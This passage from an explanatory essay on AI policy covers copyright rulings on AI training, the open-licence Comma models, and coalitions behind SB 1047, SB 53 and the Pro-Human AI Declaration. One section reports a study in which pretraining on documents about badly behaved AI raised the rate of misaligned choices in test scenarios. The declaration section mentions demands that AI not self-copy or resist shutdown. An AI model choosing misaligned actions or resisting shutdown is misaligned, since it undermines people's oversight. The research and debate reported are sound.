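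The settlement penalizes piracy heavily but does little to limit the data developers can use. Under Alsup's ruling, a developer can avoid a similar bill by buying a copy of each book, which costs far less than $3,000. The payment may have taken money from Anthropic's research. Measuring any delay would require knowing how fast the company would have moved without the lawsuit, but the settlement's terms give little reason to expect a long delay.

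Copyright owners won a clearer victory on 29 September 2026. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* describes the decision as the first US appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use. Ross Intelligence, a startup, had built a search engine for court opinions. Its contractors wrote about 25,000 training memos, using thousands of the short legal summaries that Thomson Reuters' editors write for Westlaw, a rival service. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) held for the court in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. Ross Intelligence Inc* that this was not fair use. Ross had used the summaries for a purpose highly similar to Thomson Reuters' own and hoped to compete directly with it.

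The ruling does not directly bind the makers of chatbots and image generators. Montgomery-Reeves noted that Ross's system only retrieved passages from existing opinions and created no new expression. But Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that lawyers expect to test her reasoning in pending AI suits almost immediately. Illustrators could argue that a company selling generated pictures competes with them much as Ross competed with Westlaw. Ross no longer exists, but it was a small firm with a narrow product, so its fate is poor evidence about whether copyright can slow a leading developer.

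According to Williams's *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026), the courts had still not settled the general question by 5 November 2026. None of these decisions comes close to the public-domain rule that Barnett imagined.

### Training on openly licensed text

But researchers have built models under nearly that rule. For *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) collected eight terabytes of text that was either in the public domain or under a licence allowing anyone to use, change and share it. Their 30 sources include research papers, computer code, government documents, Wikipedia and YouTube transcripts. They trained two language models called Comma on a filtered version of this text, one on 1 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and the other on 2 trillion. Each model has 7 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

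Across 11 tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding, the Comma model from the smaller training run averaged 54.7. Meta's original Llama model, which has the same number of parameters and was trained on a similar amount of unlicensed text, averaged 53.4. The Comma model trained on 2 trillion tokens averaged 57.4, compared with 55.8 for Llama 2 and 58.8 for a model from DeepSeek. At this scale, restricting the training data to open text hardly reduced performance.

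The models don't resemble a person from 95 years ago, either. About half of the Common Pile dates from 2020 or later, and the collection of books from before 1929 makes up only 1.2% of the training mixture. Scientists, programmers and Wikipedia's editors publish a great deal of new text under open licences, whereas Barnett's scenario depended on permissively licensed text being mostly old.

The limit is more likely to matter for larger models. After filtering, Kandpal and colleagues had about 1.8 terabytes of text left, which is roughly 460 billion tokens at the ratio they used. To reach 2 trillion, they had to repeat some sources up to 16 times. Qwen3 8B, a Chinese model of similar size, was trained on 36 trillion tokens and scored 71.3. Its makers also spent far more on training, so the difference in scores can't be attributed to data alone, and Kandpal and colleagues warn against treating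 the comparison as fair. Still, a developer confined to open text would run out long before reaching 36 trillion tokens. This suggests a strict rule would slow capabilities at the frontier, even though it barely affected small models.

The individual scores also give Pope some support. The first Comma model easily beat Llama on coding and academic knowledge, but scored only 62.6 to Llama's 76.2 on HellaSwag, which tests common sense about everyday situations. Kandpal and colleagues note that HellaSwag performance depends heavily on text such as personal blogs and writing about hobbies and sports, which the Common Pile mostly lacks. If models learn subtle human values from ordinary people writing about their lives, a copyright rule would remove much of that text while leaving technical material such as programming manuals. But common sense is not the same as good values, and none of the 11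 tests measured alignment.

### Changing the data to change behaviour

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of data on alignment more directly. They focused on pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict ordinary text. They suspected that a model trained on many stories and articles about treacherous AI might learn to behave the same way. They compared four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters and trained on about 550 billion tokens.

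The researchers trained one model on ordinary web text. For another, they removed most discussion of AI, along with unflattering portrayals of other intelligent non-humans. This removed about 9% of the pretraining data, which they replaced with more of the remaining text to keep the total the same. They trained the last two models on ordinary text plus AI-written documents, which made up about 1% of the total. For one model, these documents described AI systems behaving badly in high-stakes situations, and for the other, they described AI systems behaving well.

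The researchers then gave the models 4,174 scenarios, each with one aligned and one misaligned action, and recorded how often each model chose the misaligned one. They based 2,671 of the scenarios on articles and similar material about AI safety, and wrote the added documents to match these. The other 1,503 came from textbooks and had no matching documents, so they show whether the effect carried over to new situations.

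| Training text | Misaligned choices, article scenarios | Misaligned choices, textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Much of the benefit remained after the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. When the researchers also instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with good examples chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The model trained with good examples scored about 4 percentage points lower on average across seven tests of general ability.

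These are small models answering two-option questions, and Tice and colleagues could train each version only once. The models' answers may poorly predict what a far more capable system would do when acting on its own. Still, the drop from 45% to 9% is too large to dismiss, and it supports Barnett's general claim that the choice of data shapes the kind of AI developers get.

The study by Tice and colleagues gives less support to Barnett's claim about arbitrary limits. They removed text based on its subject, while a copyright law would remove text based on who owns it. They also kept the amount of data constant, so they did not test the effect of losing most of it. A closer test would run the same scenarios on the Comma models and on similar models trained on unlicensed text.

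One odd result does favour Barnett's caution. After later training, the model whose earlier training included text about badly behaved AI made fewer misaligned choices than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to train away, and they cite other work in which some toxic text in pretraining led to safer models. If harmful-looking text can help, lawmakers are unlikely to guess which texts developers will need for alignment.

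The study also suggests the concrete story that Casper wanted. Language models wrote the helpful documents, and most of those models had presumably learned from unlicensed text. Kandpal and colleagues left AI-written text out of the Common Pile because nobody has established whether it can be freely licensed. A strict copyright regime might therefore rule out this alignment method. Capabilities researchers would lose AI-written text too, but they would still have other ways to improve their models.

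The amount of text needed is small, however. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding about 500 million tokens near the end of training, less than a thousandth of the total. A developer could produce that much with a model trained on licensed text, or pay people to write some of it. Capabilities seem to depend much more on the total amount of text. A law that cut the overall supply would therefore probably slow capabilities more than it hurt this kind of alignment work, if developers could still make or buy the documents they needed.

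## What broad alliances on AI have achieved since 2023

Barnett worried about safety advocates working for laws that other groups had written for their own purposes. None of the largest campaigns on AI since 2023 has taken quite that form. In some, artists, unions and churches supported a demand that safety advocates had written, and in others the groups united to stop something they all disliked. These campaigns can't settle whether Barnett was right about the artists' copyright laws, but they show what allies want in return for their help and how useful that help is.

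### The 2023 letter and the appeal to the public

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI companies to pause their largest training runs for six months. Thousands of scientists and businesspeople signed it. Fox News was soon reporting that Democrats and Republicans were uniting around calls for regulation, according to *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter* by Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI. Silicon Valley ignored the request for a pause, Semafor reported in *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025).

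Alexander explained in *Pause For Thought* why the six-month halt had no defenders in that autumn's debate. The letter was a watered-down compromise between various positions, and people had signed it to show support for one of them. Hardly any signers wanted the halt itself. The letter got attention, but its signers had no shared demand to pursue afterwards.

Holly Elmore, who founded the US branch of the campaign group PauseAI, wanted a much stronger demand, an indefinite worldwide halt to building the most powerful models. In Alexander's summary, she argued that effective altruists were used to working with companies and regulators and had neglected protests and advertising, although the public in most Western countries already disliked AI. Elmore thought a halt would appeal to people with different worries, because it would keep job losses and misinformation from getting worse as well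 as reduce the risk of extinction. She most feared that one political party would adopt the cause and the other would then reject it, and she thought a varied membership would make that less likely.

Her plan avoids Barnett's main objection because the allies would campaign for a law that safety advocates had chosen. But public sympathy has not produced large crowds. Between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people protested outside Anthropic's San Francisco office in March 2026, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*.

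### California's SB 1047

The most ambitious attempt to pass a safety law with outside help was SB 1047, a 2024 California bill. State senator Scott Wiener introduced it with three co-sponsoring organisations, which Alexander described in *SB 1047: Our Side Of The Story*, an account based largely on anonymous supporters of the bill. The Center for AI Safety and the youth group Encode Justice were mainly concerned with the dangers of AI. Economic Security Project Action, a progressive nonprofit, wanted the state to build a computing cluster, CalCompute, for academics and others who couldn't afford their own. Alexander supposed that a deal had put both wish lists into one bill. The nonprofit got little from the bill, because legislators had reduced CalCompute to a feasibility study by the time it reached the governor, as the bill's opponents pointed out in the R Street Institute's *Coalition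 Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047*.

The rest of the bill dealt with catastrophic risks. It would have required the largest developers to adopt safeguards of their own choosing against their models causing or enabling disasters such as a pandemic or a severe cyberattack, to send their safety plans to the state attorney general, and to be able to shut down any model they directly controlled. The attorney general could have held them liable for harm or imminent threats to public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

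SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, supported the bill even though it did not protect actors' jobs or likenesses. The Service Employees International Union, with nearly two million members, and the National Organization for Women also supported it. SAG-AFTRA and the National Organization for Women each wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom, combining the sponsors' warnings with their own concerns. The Verge published both letters in *Actors union and women's groups push Gavin Newsom to sign AI safety bill* (2024). SAG-AFTRA mentioned bioweapons and attacks on infrastructure, but said it knew the dangers of AI from fake pornography of its members and the theft of their likenesses. The president of the National Organization for Women saw the bill as part of a larger effort to hold big technology companies accountable.

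On 24 September, more than 125 actors, directors and musicians published their own letter, and the number of artists supporting the bill later passed 180. The Verge's *Hollywood is coming out in force for California's AI safety bill* reports that SB 1047 was the first AI bill the union had supported that didn't directly concern its own industry. The union was then tracking 18 other AI bills, mostly about entertainment. Some allies didn't share the sponsors' fears. The comedian Adam Conover called much of the talk of a robot uprising "fluff and BS and marketing", but supported the bill because he thought the billionaires running the industry were causing other real risks.

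People with Conover's views can help a safety bill without changing it. Langosco had this kind of alliance in mind when he replied to Barnett, and it went further than he could have expected in 2022. The artists didn't ask safety advocates to campaign for copyright reform in return.

The bill passed the Assembly by 49 votes to 15 and the Senate by 29 to 9. Californians favoured it by 62% to 25% in a poll whose wording supporters and opponents had agreed on. Elon Musk supported it. After legislators made changes Anthropic had requested, the company wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Opponents included OpenAI, Google, Meta, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the US House.

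Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. He wrote in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. Alexander didn't believe him, because opponents had demanded guarantees that the bill would spare small developers, and Alexander knew of nobody who wanted to reject it for being too narrow. He suspected that Newsom was repaying donors such as the investor Ron Conway, who had given $200,000 and helped organise the technology industry when Newsom faced a recall vote in 2021.

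Alexander's explanation is plausible but incomplete. Hollywood had helped Newsom in the recall too, and the director J.J. Abrams, who signed the artists' letter, had given $32,400 to his 2022 campaign. Newsom had also said before the veto that he wanted California to keep its dominance in AI and feared a "chilling effect" on open-source developers. He may simply have found the industry's arguments more persuasive.

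Shortly before the veto, Newsom signed two bills that SAG-AFTRA had sought, which restrict the use of digital copies of performers. Someone in touch with the celebrity supporters told The Verge that some of them felt Newsom had played them. This points to a weakness in relying on allies with narrower aims, since a politician can give them what they most want and still reject the safety law. The actors kept pressing for SB 1047 after winning their own bills, but Newsom had less reason to fear their anger.

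Share prices give a rough idea of how much the bill would have cost AI companies. Prediction markets gave the bill about a 33% chance of becoming law the day before the veto, so the veto should have raised prices by about a third of the loss investors expected from the law. Alexander reported that shares in Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet and Microsoft rose by about 0.5% on average, the same as the Nasdaq index. If investors had expected the law to cut these companies' value by 3%, the veto should have raised their shares by about 1%, which is easy to miss in one day's trading, so the test can rule out only a large loss. But a law that hardly worried investors would probably not have slowed these companies much either, so its value to safety advocates was in the safety plans and the liability.

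After the veto, the podcast host Rob Wiblin asked whether people worried about extinction should join a "popular front" for a much larger bill, combining SB 1047 with rules sought by unions, actors and opponents of disinformation. Such an alliance is much closer to what Barnett had warned against. The policy writer Dean Ball also objected, calling it an "unholy alliance" that might succeed but would turn AI safety into a generic anti-technology cause. He suggested splitting SB 1047 into smaller bills on audits, transparency and whistleblower protection, and seeking agreement on each.

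Alexander replied that the sponsors had already weakened the bill considerably and the industry had fought it anyway. He wanted Ball to show that a slightly weaker bill would win over some opponents. Until then, he thought, safety advocates should compare what Ball's side and the socialists each offered and take the better deal. He had expected the left to refuse any alliance, but the socialist magazines *Jacobin* and *Current Affairs* had both covered the bill sympathetically. He thought this was partly because safety advocates had shown they would oppose large technology companies, though he admitted that the *Jacobin* writer was himself an effective altruist. He also thought the campaign had gained these potential allies without using any argument its members considered dishonest.

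Events in California partly supported Ball. In 2025, Wiener tried again with SB 53, which set transparency and safety rules for some of the largest developers. Several advocacy groups urged Newsom to sign it (StateScoop, *Advocacy groups urge Newsom to sign California's AI bill*), and he did that September. The law resembled the smaller measures Ball had recommended. But the fight over SB 1047 may have helped by making SB 53 look moderate, and Alexander had predicted a victory "next year" for a similar reason.

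### Stopping a ban on state laws

While SB 53 was before the California legislature, Congress nearly made state AI laws much harder to pass. The budget bill that the US House approved in 2025 would have barred states from regulating AI for ten years. The Senate changed the ban into a condition on federal money for broadband and AI infrastructure. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft supported the ban.

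The unusually broad opposition included 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general, the conservative Heritage Foundation and the liberal Center for American Progress, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. CalMatters (2025) reported that the Teamsters union, the civil rights organisation NAACP and the National Association of Evangelicals also joined. These groups and others opposed it for different reasons. Governors defended the powers of the states, and parents whose children had died after online harms wanted to hold companies accountable. Nicky Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* also describes religious objections to machines that might surpass human beings.

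Senator Ted Cruz, who led the effort to pass the ban, tried to divide these groups by making a deal with Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee. They agreed to shorten the ban to five years and exempt laws protecting children and Tennessee's law against copying performers' voices. *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025) reports that Cruz believed the compromise would have "passed easily" if Blackburn had not backed out. She backed out after Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and others contacted her office. On 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

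Cruz offered the performers and parents much the same deal Newsom had given the actors in California, protection for their own interests while the broader safety rules failed. It didn't work this time, because Bannon and his followers opposed giving the technology industry any such ban. The alliance was also less secure than the vote suggests, because the outcome depended on a few Republican senators. Mowshowitz's *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB* passes on a claim that Republican leaders arranged the nearly unanimous vote to save face once they knew they would lose.

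Mowshowitz was glad of the result but noted that hardly anyone had mentioned extinction. He argued that stopping a bad bill and passing a good one need different alliances. Opponents of a bad bill can each give their own reasons for wanting it to fail, but people trying to pass a good one have to agree on what it will do, so he thought they should emphasise their real reasons for wanting it.

In late 2025, supporters of the ban tried to attach it to the annual defence bill, with President Trump's endorsement. They failed again, opposed by a similar mix of child-safety groups, Bannon's supporters, safety advocates and the left, according to Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle*. These defeats of the ban are the clearest victories for broad alliances on AI. They left states free to regulate without losing federal money, which matters to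 anyone who values SB 53, but didn't themselves add any protection against extinction.

### Joint demands on superintelligence

In October 2025, a Future of Life Institute statement called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and "strong public buy-in". This was a much stronger demand than the 2023 letter's six-month pause. More than 800 public figures signed, including the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry, Bannon, the rapper will.i.am and a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, as Engadget reported in *Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and 800 others want a ban on AI 'superintelligence'*. No government has imposed the prohibition.

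The institute then looked for organisations as well as famous names. In January 2026 it brought about 90 people to a hotel in New Orleans, among them church leaders, trade unionists, progressive organisers and conservative commentators. It deliberately invited nobody from the AI industry. Tina Nguyen (2026) reports in *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* that 94% of those attending approved even the least popular item in the document they discussed.

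The institute published the result in March as *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a list of 33 principles. It repeats the demand for a ban on superintelligence and adds that AI systems must have an off-switch and must not be able to copy themselves or resist shutdown. Other principles cover the exploitation of children, labels on AI-made content, monopolies and criminal penalties for executives. Signatories include the American Federation of Teachers, SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders, PauseAI and Stephen Casper, who had accused Barnett in 2022 of attacking a straw man.

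The declaration is closer to the alliance Langosco described than to the one Barnett feared. SAG-AFTRA signed it although it contains no demand that developers pay artists or train only on licensed work. The principle nearest to these demands gives people the right to delete their personal data from training sets, a privacy rule that would leave most published text available.

But agreeing to principles commits signers to little. The Project Liberty Institute, a technology policy group, signed with a note that the provisions on liability would need more work before they could become policy. The declaration doesn't rank its 33 items, and a legislature would probably pass only a few of them. In a poll of 1,004 likely voters, published with the declaration, 73% wanted children protected from manipulative AI and 69% wanted superintelligence prohibited until proven safe. Support for the two measures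 was similar, but giving up superintelligence would hurt the industry much more than protecting children from chatbots. If the allies have to bargain, they are most likely to lose the ban on superintelligence.

Randi Weingarten, who leads the teachers' union, told Tina Nguyen that her members could put only limited pressure on lawmakers on their own, but that lawmakers would be nervous if several unions, churches and political opponents all wanted the same thing. According to Hardin (2026), in *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition*, the Future of Life Institute planned to spend up to $8 million on advertising, starting in five states. As a charity, it can't endorse candidates.

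### Arguing openly about extinction

Barnett thought safety advocates would do better to argue openly for regulation on the grounds that AI might kill everyone. Evidence since then suggests that this approach works better with politicians than with the public. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that the campaign group ControlAI, with a team of three, used warnings about extinction to persuade more than a hundred parliamentarians from different parties to publicly support safety measures. The post's main argument is that the same message works badly for getting ordinary people to organise or vote. In a 2025 poll that Transformer cites, extinction came last among the public's concerns about AI in every demographic group.

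The sponsors of SB 1047 used both approaches. They argued openly about the risk of catastrophe, as Barnett would have wanted, and also welcomed allies with other motives. The two approaches are compatible as long as safety advocates write the bill.

Ben Landau-Taylor objects to the open approach itself. In *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (2025), an essay in the magazine *Palladium*, he argues that warnings about superintelligence helped create the companies that safety advocates now fear. DeepMind found some of its first investors through the AI-safety movement, and the movement's arguments inspired OpenAI's founders. He expects governments to respond to the warnings by building powerful AI for their armed forces. This history is a good reason to doubt that alarming people will make them careful, but it doesn't show that campaigning about jobs or copyright would work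 better. His prediction also assumes that governments would not otherwise notice AI's military value.

### Credibility and focus

Some safety advocates feared that the people who build AI would lose respect for them if they campaigned against it. In her 2022 essay, Grace quoted a warning from the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes that AI researchers would come to see them as Luddites. The campaign for SB 1047 offers some evidence against this. More than 110 current and former employees of leading AI companies signed a letter supporting the bill, even though the actors' union also supported it. But the bill was a narrow law about catastrophes, and the employees might have responded very differently to a campaign to stop developers from using most books and pictures.

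Safety advocates can also damage their own credibility. The Center for AI Safety hired John Sherman as director of public engagement and parted with him little more than two weeks later, after recordings surfaced in which he said the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. He later said he regretted the language. In April 2026, police arrested a man over a firebomb attack on the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The suspect had reportedly written about extinction and posted in PauseAI's public chat forum. PauseAI condemned the attack. Transformer describes both cases, which involved fear of extinction rather than anger about jobs or art.

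Landau-Taylor describes a slower loss, that of the movement's name. People worried about extinction first called their cause "AI safety", he writes, but groups concerned with misinformation and biased algorithms took over the name to borrow its intellectual authority. The original group moved to "AI alignment" and lost that name the same way. He offers little evidence about the newcomers' motives, and "safety" is such an ordinary word that its meaning may have widened without any plan. By his account, this happened while safety advocates were still divided over whether to form alliances at all, so refusing allies would not have protected the name.

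The commentator Anton Leicht told Transformer he worried that a popular movement might take up so many causes that it dropped the risk of extinction, since the issues that draw crowds, such as halting the construction of data centres, don't necessarily make good policy. He also feared that a badly run campaign would waste the movement's two main assets, its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First answered that Congress will legislate on AI anyway, and that the organised groups that take part will shape the result. Dzoldzaya and Barnett had the same disagreement in 2022.

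The best experimental evidence concerns the opposite fear, that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI is already causing. Hoes and Gilardi tested warnings about existential risk in a series of experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, the warnings made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms. This should reassure artists and unions who wonder whether joining safety advocates will overshadow their own complaints. The experiments didn't test whether campaigning about jobs or children makes people care less about extinction. They also measured individuals' worries, so they don't resolve Leicht's concern about what stays in a bill after months of bargaining. The Senate fight of 2025 is more worrying evidence on that point, since the allies won with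 almost no mention of extinction.
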